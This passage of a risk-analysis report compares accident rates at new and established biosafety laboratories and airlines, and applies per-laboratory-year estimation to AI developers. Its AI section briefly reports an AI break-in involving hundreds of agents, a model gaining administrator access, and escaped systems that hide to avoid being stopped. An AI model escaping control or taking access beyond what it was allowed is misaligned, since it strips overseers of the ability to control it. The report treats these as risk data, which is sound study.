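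Experts had a plausible reason to worry about newcomers. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* describes most of the older BSL-4 laboratories as having had exceptional safety records. A small group of scientists spent their careers in them, and the directors usually did research there and trained new staff in person. Rapid expansion makes such apprenticeship harder because the same few experienced people have to train many more newcomers. *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network* describes a similar problem in India, where several government departments built BSL-3 laboratories quickly and staffed them unevenly.

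New laboratories can also learn from established ones. In India, two leading institutes have trained staff from 22 BSL-3 laboratories, and China helped Sierra Leone build and run its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory. New buildings may have safer equipment too, so a well-supported new laboratory could in principle be safer than an old one with worn-out pipes.

### SARS, Pirbright and Texas A&M

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread to many countries in 2003. Garbuglia and colleagues count six escapes of the virus from laboratories in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic ended: one from a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four from the same BSL-3 laboratory in China. In Singapore, the SARS virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus, and investigators found poorly trained staff and students, bad record-keeping,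 faulty equipment and problems with the air filters. The four Chinese escapes are a reason not to treat accidents as independent events, since whatever was wrong at that laboratory evidently kept causing infections.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in England, where several high-containment laboratories worked with the live virus. The disease rarely affects people but spreads very easily among livestock, and an earlier British epidemic had cost taxpayers more than £3 billion. The farm animals had a 1967 strain that no longer circulated anywhere but was still used to make vaccines, which suggested that it came from the laboratories. Investigators found cracked drains with tree roots growing into them. They suspected that contaminated waste water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried the virus away in mud. Responsibility for maintaining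 an important pipe had been in dispute. The laboratories shared the drains, so the damage was also a common cause of risk.

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, an infection that can damage the heart and nervous system, while cleaning a chamber in which researchers had sprayed *Brucella* bacteria into the air. The bacteria did not leak into the community. The worker had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis, and was by many accounts highly competent. But tuberculosis bacteria usually have to reach the lungs to infect someone, while *Brucella* can enter through the eyes, and the worker's safety glasses did not fit tightly. Rhodes suggests that experience with tuberculosis may have given the worker a false sense of security. By that reasoning, even an established organisation can make a newcomer's mistakes when it takes on an unfamiliar hazard.

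CDC inspectors visited the university 13 days after the exposure and found 47 breaches of the rules but missed the exposure itself. The worker was diagnosed in April. The university did not report the case to the CDC, although the law required it to, and officials did not mention it when GAO staff asked them in November whether anyone had been exposed. About a year after the diagnosis, a campaign group came across the case in documents obtained for another purpose. The CDC then investigated and found unauthorised experiments, missing vials and signs that several other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. It ordered the university to stop all its work with select agents, the first time it had done this to a whole institution.

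### The published record

Several researchers have tried to list such events systematically. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, collected cases from academic papers, official reports and the news. They left out infections among people treating patients, since those do not come from research. They found that no earlier list was complete, partly because the lists rely on laboratories to report their own cases. Lists also go out of date as old accidents come to light.

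Garbuglia and colleagues report that a review by Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe* found 309 cases from 2000 to 2021, or about 14 a year worldwide. The cases involved 51 pathogens and included eight deaths. The review attributed 69% of events to staff not following procedures correctly. Of the escapes beyond the people working with the pathogen, 75% involved the second most dangerous of four groups of pathogens and about 6% involved the most dangerous. These percentages would fit a total of 16 escapes, so the published record of escapes is very small.

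One large accident can do more harm than all the cases in such a list combined. In 2019, expired disinfectant allowed *Brucella* to escape into the air in Lanzhou, China. By November 2020, the city's health authorities had reported 10,528 cases. This accident would count as one event in a tally, the same as the single infection in Texas.

American records of select agents contain far more reports because the law requires laboratories to report any release. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a total of 639 release reports to the CDC between 2004 and 2010, about 91 a year. Eleven of them, fewer than 2%, involved an infected worker, and none of those workers died or infected anyone else.

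### Whether leaks have risen with the number of laboratories

Filippa Lentzos, who started the King's College London count with Gregory Koblentz, says in Medical Brief's *More than 100 labs studying deadly viruses, mapping project finds* (2023), "The more labs and people working with dangerous pathogens, the higher the risks." If the risk per laboratory stayed the same as laboratories multiplied, the total risk would rise, and the record should show more accidents.

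At first sight, recorded laboratory infections appear to have fallen as the number of high-containment laboratories grew. A list published in 1976 contained 3,921 infections. A later review, covering 1979 to 2004, gives figures that add up to 1,154. Blacksell and colleagues found 309 cases for 2000 to 2021, when the number of high-containment laboratories was growing fastest.

These totals are not comparable. The 1976 list built on a survey sent to about 5,000 laboratories, whereas the later reviews relied on published accounts and so missed infections that nobody wrote up. Many of the infections, including more than half of the 1,154, also came from ordinary hospital laboratories, so a fall in the total could reflect better practice in testing patients' samples rather than any change in BSL-3 or BSL-4 research.

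The American figures for 2004 to 2010 are more useful, but a single total for seven years cannot show a trend. Even a yearly breakdown of the 11 infections would not help much. Assuming the number of BSL-3 laboratories stayed at its 2008 level for the next two years, a constant risk per laboratory would put about 3.3 of the infections in the first three years and 7.7 in the last four. If the growth in laboratories had made no difference to the total, the split would be 4.7 and 6.3. Chance could easily shift one or two infections between the two periods, so the data would not be enough to tell which was true.

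The 639 release reports are enough to reveal a trend, but a rise in reports could mean either more releases or more honest reporting. At Texas A&M, blood tests showed that some workers had high levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever, which can be a sign of exposure. After the CDC's investigation, the university reported each new result like this. It stopped when it decided that an exposure counted only if the person fell ill. The CDC disagreed and began to draft clearer guidance. The number of reports from the university would therefore have risen and fallen as the definition of an exposure changed, even if the laboratory had been equally safe throughout.

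There is also no good baseline from before the expansion. Until Congress changed the law in 2002, only laboratories that sent or received select agents had to register, and full registration of those that only kept them began in November 2003. The anthrax letters led to both the building programme and the stricter rules, so American records became reasonably complete only after the growth had begun.

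The experts GAO interviewed thought laboratories very likely fail to report many incidents that do no serious harm. Reporting can lead to bad publicity or a loss of funding, and people tend to blame the infected worker. Some infections go unnoticed because early symptoms often resemble flu and may appear weeks after exposure.

Under-reporting probably varies between laboratories and over time, so it could hide a trend as well as lower the totals. A new laboratory may be less able to recognise an exposure, and a famous one may have more to lose by admitting it.

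### Whether newcomers have more accidents

Some of the best-known failures happened at experienced institutions, such as Pirbright, a long-established centre for research on animal diseases. In 2002, the Army found that anthrax bacteria had escaped into unprotected parts of a building at Fort Detrick, one of the two original BSL-4 sites, and criticised the site's lax safety procedures.

The other original site, the CDC, had several failures. In June 2007, lightning cut off both the main and the backup power to its new BSL-4 building, which shut down the system that keeps air from flowing out. Builders working next door had earlier cut an earthing cable without anyone noticing. The building held no live pathogens yet. In 2014, CDC staff failed to kill anthrax bacteria properly. That year the CDC also sent another laboratory a sample of mild bird flu contaminated with the much more dangerous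 H5N1 strain, and the recipients discovered the mistake.

These cases show that experienced laboratories still have accidents, but not that new ones are just as safe. Established laboratories have operated for many more years, so they could have most of the accidents even if their yearly risk was lower. If five old laboratories have each run for 30 years and ten new ones for three years each, the old group has 150 laboratory-years and the new group has 30. Even if the new laboratories had twice the yearly risk, the old group would still have about 71% of the accidents. Outsiders may also examine famous institutions more closely than obscure ones.

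*Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) has the same problem. It describes nine incidents in which laboratory workers became infected, and most of these workers had years of experience. But if most people who handle pathogens are experienced, most of those infected will be too. Six of the nine incidents involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, common bacteria that most laboratories handle below BSL-3.

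Evidence about individuals gives some support to the experts' view. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments in which people transferred liquids containing a fluorescent dye, which revealed any spills. The error rate ranged from one to 26 per 1,000 steps and varied with experience. In a survey they cite, 43% of students answered questions about laboratory ventilation correctly, compared with 69% of laboratory workers. But these results do not directly show a difference between new and old organisations, because a new one can hire experienced staff and an old one can rely heavily on students.

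A fair test would compare new and old laboratories that do similar work, count the years each has operated, and find accidents without relying on the laboratories' own reports. A comparison based on official records alone could mislead. Those records showed no exposures at Texas A&M in 2006 until the campaign group obtained the university's documents, so before then the comparison would have placed it among the safest laboratories in the country.

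## Estimating risk per laboratory-year and applying the method to AI

The record of leaks is too sparse to show directly whether accidents rise with the number of laboratories. Some researchers have instead estimated the risk one laboratory poses in one year, then used that to calculate the total for many laboratories and years. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* explains that this is possible because a laboratory accident can cause a pandemic only through a known series of events. Analysts can estimate the chance of each event from past accidents and models of how disease spreads, though the results are very uncertain.

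The best-known estimate of risk per laboratory-year came from a dispute about influenza research. A few laboratories had created bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between mammals, partly to learn whether bird flu might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, the American government paused new funding for such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* and offered a rough calculation to show what a proper risk assessment would involve.

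### The 2014 estimate

The calculation starts with the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected. American laboratories registered to hold select agents reported four infections at BSL-3 between 2004 and 2010. An average of 292 laboratories were registered each year, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is a chance of about 0.2% per laboratory-year.

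An infected worker may not infect anyone else. A computer simulation had put the chance that a flu infection of this kind would escape control and spread widely at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied 0.2% by the wider range, which gives 0.01% to 0.12%, and put the chance of starting a pandemic at roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.

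To estimate the death toll, they assumed that a flu pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. The 60% figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. These inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article as first printed has 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from these inputs.) Multiplying these tolls by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected 1,700 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year.

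With only four infections, the estimated rate is very uncertain. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of four is 1.1 to 10.2, which corresponds to an infection rate between 0.05% and 0.5%. The 2,044 laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, because the CDC had not published separate figures. Leaving them out would raise the rate. But the 292 "laboratories" were registered organisations, and those with BSL-3 laboratories had several each on average, so the rate for a single laboratory could be several times lower.

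In another set of records, BSL-3 staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US government research institute, had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003. This is about one infection a year for every 100 full-time workers, which implies a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons their figures might be too high. Most of this research takes place in laboratories with more protection than ordinary BSL-3, and a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. They also thought the danger would grow as less experienced laboratories took up the work, including some in countries with looser standards. Like the experts GAO consulted, they had no separate accident rate for newcomers.

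### One infection in a million years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, ran one of the laboratories doing this research. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he objected that a national average is a poor guide to the risk at a laboratory with exceptional precautions.

Fouchier's calculation starts from the same American records. About 10,000 people a year had access to select agents over seven years, or 70,000 person-years, and none of the reported infections involved a virus. Fouchier therefore took the chance of a viral infection to be less than 1 in 70,000 per person-year. The Rotterdam staff handled the virus inside airtight cabinets, had extensive training and worked in pairs with animals, so Fouchier divided this by ten. A vaccine would prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and antiviral drugs taken after an accident would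 prevent 80% of the rest. The result is about 1 in 10 million per person-year. With ten staff, the laboratory could expect less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance of onward spread. He assumed that a vaccinated and treated worker would give off about a hundredth as much virus, that quarantine would cut contacts by another factor of 100, and that the virus would spread at most half as well as a pandemic strain. With these adjustments, he estimated that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

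In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of ten for better precautions arbitrary. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. Precautions inside one laboratory also don't help if a dangerous sample leaves it by mistake, as happened three times at the CDC in 2014.

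Fouchier's method also multiplies the failure rates of the precautions as if they failed independently. But antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the accident. If both always worked as Fouchier assumed, together they would cut the risk to 0.2% of what it would otherwise be. If one accident in ten went unnoticed, they would cut it only to about 10%, making the final risk about 50 times higher than Fouchier calculated. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) cites a simulation in which 5% to 15% of escapes were never detected, so one in ten is not a pessimistic assumption.

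When an estimated risk is very low, the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong can be greater than the estimated risk itself. Lipsitch and Inglesby take this point from the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's method is mistaken and that the true infection rate is 0.2% a year after all. The overall chance of an infection is then about 21 in a million a year, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

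Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, later accepted that the factor of ten needed further analysis and that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses. Fouchier still thought critics should say how much each precaution reduced the risk instead of relying on historical averages. This is a reasonable demand, but nobody had good measurements of those reductions.

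Official estimates have changed just as much. Klotz and Sylvester describe two that the Department of Homeland Security made for a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas. The first was about a 70% chance over 50 years, or 2.4% a year, that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection. The second was 0.11% over 50 years, roughly a thousand times lower per year. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, criticised the second estimate for unsupported assumptions about how rarely people make mistakes.

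### What a clean record shows

Fouchier's argument relied on a record with no viral infections. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that when no events occur in n laboratory-years, the usual upper limit on the true rate is 3/n, not 1/n.

The chance of no events in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)^n, where p here is the chance of an infection in one laboratory-year. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3. The limit is therefore

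p ≈ 3/n

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical treatments, recommends this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30. It also advises asking how hard researchers looked for harm, because a drug trial that never checks patients' livers will not find liver damage.

With 2,044 laboratory-years, the limit is 0.15%, compared with the 0.05% that Fouchier used. Even 0.15% is too low, because many of those laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked on bacteria or at other biosafety levels. If only 500 of them came from BSL-3 laboratories working on viruses (a number chosen for illustration), the limit would be 0.6%, three times the 0.2% rate that Fouchier was disputing. At 0.2%, those laboratories would have had a 37% chance of reporting no infections.

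The same reasoning applies to pandemics. In *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, Klotz searched scientific publications from 2012 to 2018 and found at least 14 organisations doing the most worrying kinds of flu research. If all 14 had done this work for all seven years without causing a pandemic, the record would cover 98 laboratory-years. That would put an upper limit of about 3% on the estimated risk per laboratory-year, which is 30 times the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. If the risk were 0.1%, the top of that range, there would be a 91% chance of no pandemic in 98 laboratory-years.

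David Manheim, who co-wrote the list of incidents described in the previous section, thinks the 2014 estimate is at least ten times too high per worker. He argues that most accidents infect nobody and most infections do not spread. The first point doesn't affect the estimate, which counts infections, not accidents. The second point matters because it suggests that the 5% to 60% chance of spread is too high.

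The highest figure, 0.6% per worker-year, is hard to believe if many people do this work. With 200 full-time workers, it would mean more than one pandemic a year on average. With ten, it would mean a 6% chance each year, which several years without a pandemic could not rule out. If Manheim is right, the range per worker-year falls to between 0.005% and 0.06% or lower.

### How the total grows

Klotz and Sylvester, who published the 0.2% infection rate a few months before Lipsitch and Inglesby did, also calculated the combined risk for a group of laboratories, using the formula from the start of this report with laboratory-years as the exponent. Ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infected worker taking a pathogen into the community.

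If the 14 organisations in Klotz's search carried on for 30 years, they would accumulate 420 laboratory-years. The chance of at least one pandemic would be about 4% at Lipsitch and Inglesby's low rate of 0.01%, and 34% at their high rate of 0.1%. Doubling the number of organisations would raise these figures to 8% and 57%.

Klotz (2015) used the same arithmetic against Fouchier in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, imagining 30 laboratories working for ten years. The table gives the chance of at least one infection in those 300 laboratory-years. Its first row uses Klotz's later estimate, based on incident reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research.

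| Basis for the infection rate | Rate per laboratory-year | At least one infection in 300 laboratory-years |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports to the NIH, low estimate | 1.6% | 99% |
| Select agent records | 0.2% | 45% |
| Klotz's guess for laboratories with strict precautions | 0.02% | 5.8% |
| Fouchier's estimate for Rotterdam | 0.0001% | 0.03% |

Klotz could not explain why the NIH reports gave a much higher rate than the select agent records. Part of the difficulty was counting laboratory-years. The reports described 13 infections at 58 organisations, but many organisations sent in their first report only after a serious accident. Counting each organisation from its first report gives a rate of 2.8%, and assuming all of them had operated since 2004 gives the 1.6% in the table.

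Fouchier replied that little more than a handful of laboratories did this research, and that all of them took rigorous precautions. With six laboratories instead of 30, the chance of an infection in ten years would be 11% at the rate from the select agent records and 0.006% at Fouchier's rate. The disagreement about the rate changes the result by a factor of up to 2,000, compared with about five at most for the disagreement about the number of laboratories.

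A single careless laboratory can therefore account for nearly all the risk. If thirty laboratories were all as safe as Fouchier claims, the chance of an infection in ten years would be 0.03%. If one of them instead had the average American rate of 0.2% a year, the chance would be 2%, nearly all of it from that laboratory. If newcomers are less careful, one of them could add more risk than dozens of careful laboratories combined.

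Klotz argued that the risk was unacceptable even at Fouchier's infection rate. With a 10% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic killing 140 million people, the 0.03% in the table gives an expected toll of 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. Fouchier objected that Klotz had replaced the much lower estimate of onward spread without explaining why. The highest value in that estimate gives an expected toll of about one death for all 30 laboratories over the ten years.

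In a later assessment for the American government, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is no higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory. But the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA 1 2 2016* (2017) says Gryphon "basically guesses" the infection rate on which its absolute figures depend.

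### The same steps for AI

The laboratory method requires a unit of exposure, an initiating event, the probability that the event escalates, and an estimate of the damage, each of which has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Step | Flu research | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | One laboratory-year | One developer-year |
| Initiating event | A worker catches the virus | An AI system escapes its developer's control |
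| Escalation | The infection spreads around the world | Nobody contains the system before it does catastrophic harm |
| Consequence | People infected multiplied by the death rate | Deaths or damage, with no agreed way to calculate them |

Counting catastrophes directly avoids the middle steps. Suppose ten developers work for three years without a catastrophic accident. With 30 developer-years and no catastrophes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% per developer-year (9.5% by exact calculation). At that rate, ten developers would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe every year, so three years without one provide very little reassurance.

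The 10% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The same record would be unsurprising if the true rate were one in a million. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 30 years for ten developers. Lowering it to 0.1% would take those ten developers 300 years.

Evidence accumulates faster with more developers. If the OECD's count of language model developers rose steadily from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, they accumulated about 63 developer-years. With no catastrophe in that time, the limit would be about 5%. But this calculation counts a small company that trains a modest model the same as OpenAI. If only frontier developers can cause a catastrophe, the other developers' safe years are no evidence about the risk from frontier developers, much as years of safe work with harmless bacteria would be little evidence about the risk of working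 with Ebola.

The choice of unit is also debatable. A developer may train one model in a year or several, and run a few thousand copies or many millions. In the laboratory estimates, the rate changes severalfold depending on whether one counts organisations, individual laboratories or hours of work. For AI, the possible units include training runs, models, agents and hours of computing, and their numbers have been growing at different speeds.

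### Counting near misses

Because there have been no catastrophes to count, the laboratory method counts smaller accidents that could have led to one. The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate. If it were the only such event in 30 developer-years, the accident rate would be about 3.3% per developer-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 19%. Counting OpenAI's June incident, in which a model gained administrator access, as a separate event would double the estimate, and undisclosed accidents could raise it much further.

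Laboratories also have trouble counting infections, but a blood test can show whether someone has caught a disease, and no comparable test exists for whether an AI system has escaped control. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so someone could count it as one accident or 700.

An estimate would then need the chance that such an event becomes a catastrophe. With ten developers and a rate of 3.3%, the yearly risk is about 0.003% if that chance is one in 10,000, and about 3.3% if it is one in ten. The result varies a thousandfold depending on this guess, and we can't use the record to narrow the range. We can infer from one break-in that stopped short of catastrophe only that the chance of escalation is probably below 95%.

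Epidemiologists have better data, because they can measure how many people each infected person infects on average and how much this varies. Klotz uses a model based on these two quantities to estimate that a virus whose carriers infect 1.5 others on average has up to a 40% chance of causing a pandemic after one release. The chance is only about 10% if a few carriers cause most of the infections, because the outbreak is then more likely to die out early.

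Researchers can also use the models to estimate how much a precaution would help. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, one of whom had caught a virus similar to the original strain of COVID-19. Without routine testing, 42% of the simulations led to at least 50 infections within 100 days. Testing the workers once a week reduced this to 20–30%, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly people who tested positive isolated.

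Researchers have no agreed model of this kind for an escaped AI system. Its spread would depend on whether it could copy itself, obtain computing power and hide, and on how well other people's computers were protected. It might also choose its actions to avoid being stopped, which a virus cannot do. Even for flu, a well-studied disease, the estimated probability of escalation ranged from 5% to 60%.

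### A risk that changes every year

The laboratory estimate uses infections from 2004 to 2010 to judge the risk in later years. This is imperfect because equipment and training change, but the bacteria that infected workers in 2004 were much the same in 2010. AI developers replace their models within months, often with more capable ones, so a year without an accident is only indirect evidence about the risk from the next year's models.

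Suppose the risk per developer doubles every year as models become more capable. If ten developers go three years without a catastrophic accident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 29% on the risk per developer in the fourth year. If developers instead learn quickly and the risk halves every year, the limit is about 2%. The past record is the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on an assumption about how capability and safety will change.

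This makes it especially hard to tell whether newcomers are more dangerous. Three new developers with two clean years each have only six developer-years between them, which is consistent with a yearly risk of up to 39% per developer. A newcomer could be far more dangerous than an established developer, or just as safe, and have the same record. By the time the record was long enough to tell the difference, the newcomer would be training different models, to which the record might not apply.

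## Firm size, experience and accidents in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power

Airlines, unlike AI developers and high-containment laboratories, have had enough serious accidents to show whether newcomers are more dangerous than established organisations. American scheduled airlines had 201 accidents between 1990 and 1994 alone, and because officials also count flights, researchers can compare accidents per flight as well as per company. Chemical plants and nuclear power stations also have long accident records, but these are harder to relate to a firm's age or size.

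### New airlines after deregulation

The American government limited competition between airlines until 1978. Many new airlines then entered the market, and several economists tested whether they were less safe than the old ones. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviews the results, which conflict.

| Study | Data | Measure | New airlines compared with established ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Higgins | 19 new airlines, 1979–86 | Passenger's risk of death per flight | About 14 times as high |
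| Oster and Zorn | Jet airlines, 1979–85 | Fatal accidents per departure | About 4 times as high |
| Oster and Zorn | Jet airlines, 1979–85 | All accidents per departure | No significant difference |
| Kanafani and Keeler | 25 new airlines, 1982–85 | All accidents per departure | No significant difference |
| Evans | 105 airlines, 1970–87 | All accidents per departure, other things equal | About half as high |

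New airlines appear no less safe than established ones in studies that count all accidents, but much less safe in studies that count deaths or fatal accidents. The choice of measure matters because American officials count a passenger's broken ankle in turbulence as one accident, just as they count a crash that kills everyone on board.

The figures for fatal accidents are more relevant to catastrophes, but they rest on very few events. Only three of the 19 airlines in the first row had a fatal accident, and each had one. With three events, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the measured rate to nearly three times it. The fatal accident rate of new airlines could therefore have been anywhere from three to 40 times that of established ones.

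The results also depend on which airlines count as new. World Airlines had two accidents in 1981–85 and a fatal accident rate of 51 per million departures, far above any other airline's. It was new to scheduled flights between states, but it had run charter flights before deregulation. Most studies group it with People Express, which was a newly founded company, and Pacific Southwest, which had flown within California since 1948.

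Evans suggests that new airlines did well in his study because regulators watched them more closely. Pilot error may explain the opposite result. Oster and Zorn found that, per million departures, new airlines had 0.60 accidents that began with a pilot's error, compared with 0.16 for the largest established airlines. The new airlines' pilots may have had less experience or training.

Flying as a whole became safer over the same period. Barnett and Higgins put a passenger's risk of death on an American domestic jet flight at 1 in 2.5 million for 1971–78 and 1 in 7.4 million for 1979–86. For established airlines alone, the 1979–86 risk was 1 in 11.8 million. By these figures, new airlines made about 5% of the flights and accounted for about 40% of the risk. An industry can become safer while gaining operators, but in this case the new airlines seem to have offset part of the improvement.

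### The first five years

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared 79 airlines in their first five years of operation with 203 established ones, using records from 1990 to 1994. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for the established ones. GAO also counted incidents, which are less serious events such as engine faults, and separated commuter airlines from those using larger aircraft (more than 30 seats, or an equivalent load).

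| Events per 100,000 departures | New airlines | Established airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, larger aircraft | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| Accidents, commuter airlines | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents, larger aircraft | 11.5 | 5.1 |
| Incidents, commuter airlines | 7.6 | 5.8 |

Part of the overall gap arises because commuter airlines, which have more accidents per flight than most others, made about 86% of the new airlines' flights but only a third of the established airlines' flights. If each type of new airline had matched the rate of its established equivalent, the new airlines would have had about 9.5 accidents instead of 13. At those rates, chance alone would produce 13 or more about one time in six, so the accident figures are weak evidence that newcomers are worse. The striking rate for new airlines with larger aircraft comes from four accidents at three companies.

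The incident figures are stronger. New airlines had 176 incidents, compared with 123 expected by the same calculation. But 41 of the 79 new airlines had no incidents, so the average doesn't describe a typical newcomer well.

The incident rate peaked after the first year. For new airlines with larger aircraft, it more than tripled between the first year and the second. Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, told GAO they didn't know why, but their theory was that fleets had grown faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. If that is right, rapid expansion is more dangerous than inexperience alone.

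GAO's rates are per flight, but p in the formula for total risk is the chance of an accident per organisation per year. The 203 established airlines had more accidents per airline, about 0.9 over the five years compared with 0.16 for the 79 new ones, because they flew so much more. Many of the new airlines operated for only part of the period, which exaggerates the contrast. A new airline can therefore have a higher accident rate per flight and still add less to the total risk than an established one.

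### Profit, size and experience

Age is only one way in which airlines differ. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 to find out what else affected their accident rates. The statistical model multiplies each airline's number of departures by an accident rate that depends on its characteristics:

expected accidents = departures × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

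Each x is a characteristic, such as the previous year's profit margin or the total distance the airline has flown, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic affects the rate. The model also allows for the general improvement in safety over time.

Profitable airlines had fewer accidents. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the next year fell by about 7%, for example from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. Rose found the same pattern when comparing each airline's more and less profitable years, so good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable can't be the whole explanation.

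Size alone made no clear difference to accident rates. Among airlines that broke even, the estimated rate for small ones was 6% above that for medium-sized ones, but the data are consistent with anything from 26% below to 52% above. The link between profits and reported incidents did vary with size. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, while at the largest airlines, higher profits went with slightly more. Rose suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines can more easily borrow to pay for safety in a bad year. The sample left out commuter airlines, which did not publish reliable accounts, so even its small airlines were big by the standards of the industry.

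Airlines with more experience had fewer fatal accidents, but not clearly fewer accidents overall. Each additional billion miles that an airline had flown was associated with about 22% fewer fatal accidents per departure (95% confidence interval 1% to 38%). Among 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, an extra 2.5 billion miles was associated with 63% fewer reported incidents. The accident results match the earlier studies, in which new airlines had worse records on fatal accidents but not on accidents overall.

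Later research complicates the result on profit. A study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in a Brigham Young University news release, found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Financial trouble may therefore not be a reliable sign of danger.

### Small airlines and tighter rules

Commuter airlines give a better idea of how very small operators compare. Between 1979 and 1985, they had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, compared with 0.38 for the largest jet airlines. The 20 biggest commuter airlines had 0.67. But small operators often fly propeller aircraft into airports with poor navigation equipment, so their higher death rate does not prove that they take less care.

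Rose describes two findings that suggest care matters too. In the 1970s, small airlines that flew under a larger partner in the Allegheny commuter network matched the safety record of the jet airlines. In 1978, the FAA tightened its rules on pil
ots' qualifications, training and maintenance for commuter airlines, and their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate. Most of the fall was in accidents that the new rules could plausibly prevent, such as those due to equipment failure and pilot error. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the fall is much larger than most of the differences between old and new airlines.

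### ValuJet

The best-known accident at a new American airline was the loss of ValuJet Flight 592, which caught fire soon after leaving Miami on 11 May 1996 and crashed into the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. According to FlightGlobal, the company had started in October 1993 with two old DC-9 jets and had more than 50 aircraft two and a half years later. It used 11 contractors for heavy maintenance.

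The fire began in the cargo hold with a set of oxygen generators, canisters that become extremely hot when they produce oxygen. SabreTech, one of the contractors, had sent them to ValuJet in cardboard boxes. According to the *ValuJet592 Accident Report*, no mechanic had told SabreTech's stock clerk what the canisters were. The clerk saw green tags on them, assumed they were empty, and described them that way on the paperwork. A ValuJet worker heard a clink and felt objects moving inside the boxes, but loaded them anyway.

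Both pilots were experienced, the captain with 8,928 hours of flying and the first officer with 6,448. But the company was new, and the accident arose from its dealings with a contractor.

ValuJet had also been an outlier before the crash. In *Flight International*, Lopez, Walker and Learmount reported government figures showing that it had already had five accidents, none of them fatal, or 4.228 per 100,000 departures. That was 14 times the rate of the eight biggest American airlines, which was 0.298. The ten new low-cost airlines in the comparison, including ValuJet, had a combined rate of 0.335, so the other nine had a rate below that and were about as safe as the biggest airlines. The combined rate alone would not have revealed how much higher ValuJet's was.

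FlightGlobal reported that the FAA began a special review of ValuJet in February 1996 because of its unusually fast growth and four safety incidents in two months. The airline kept flying, and the crash happened about three months later. More broadly, GAO found that between 1990 and 1994 the FAA had inspected new airlines with larger aircraft about three times as often as established ones, but had not consistently inspected those with the worst records more than those with the best.

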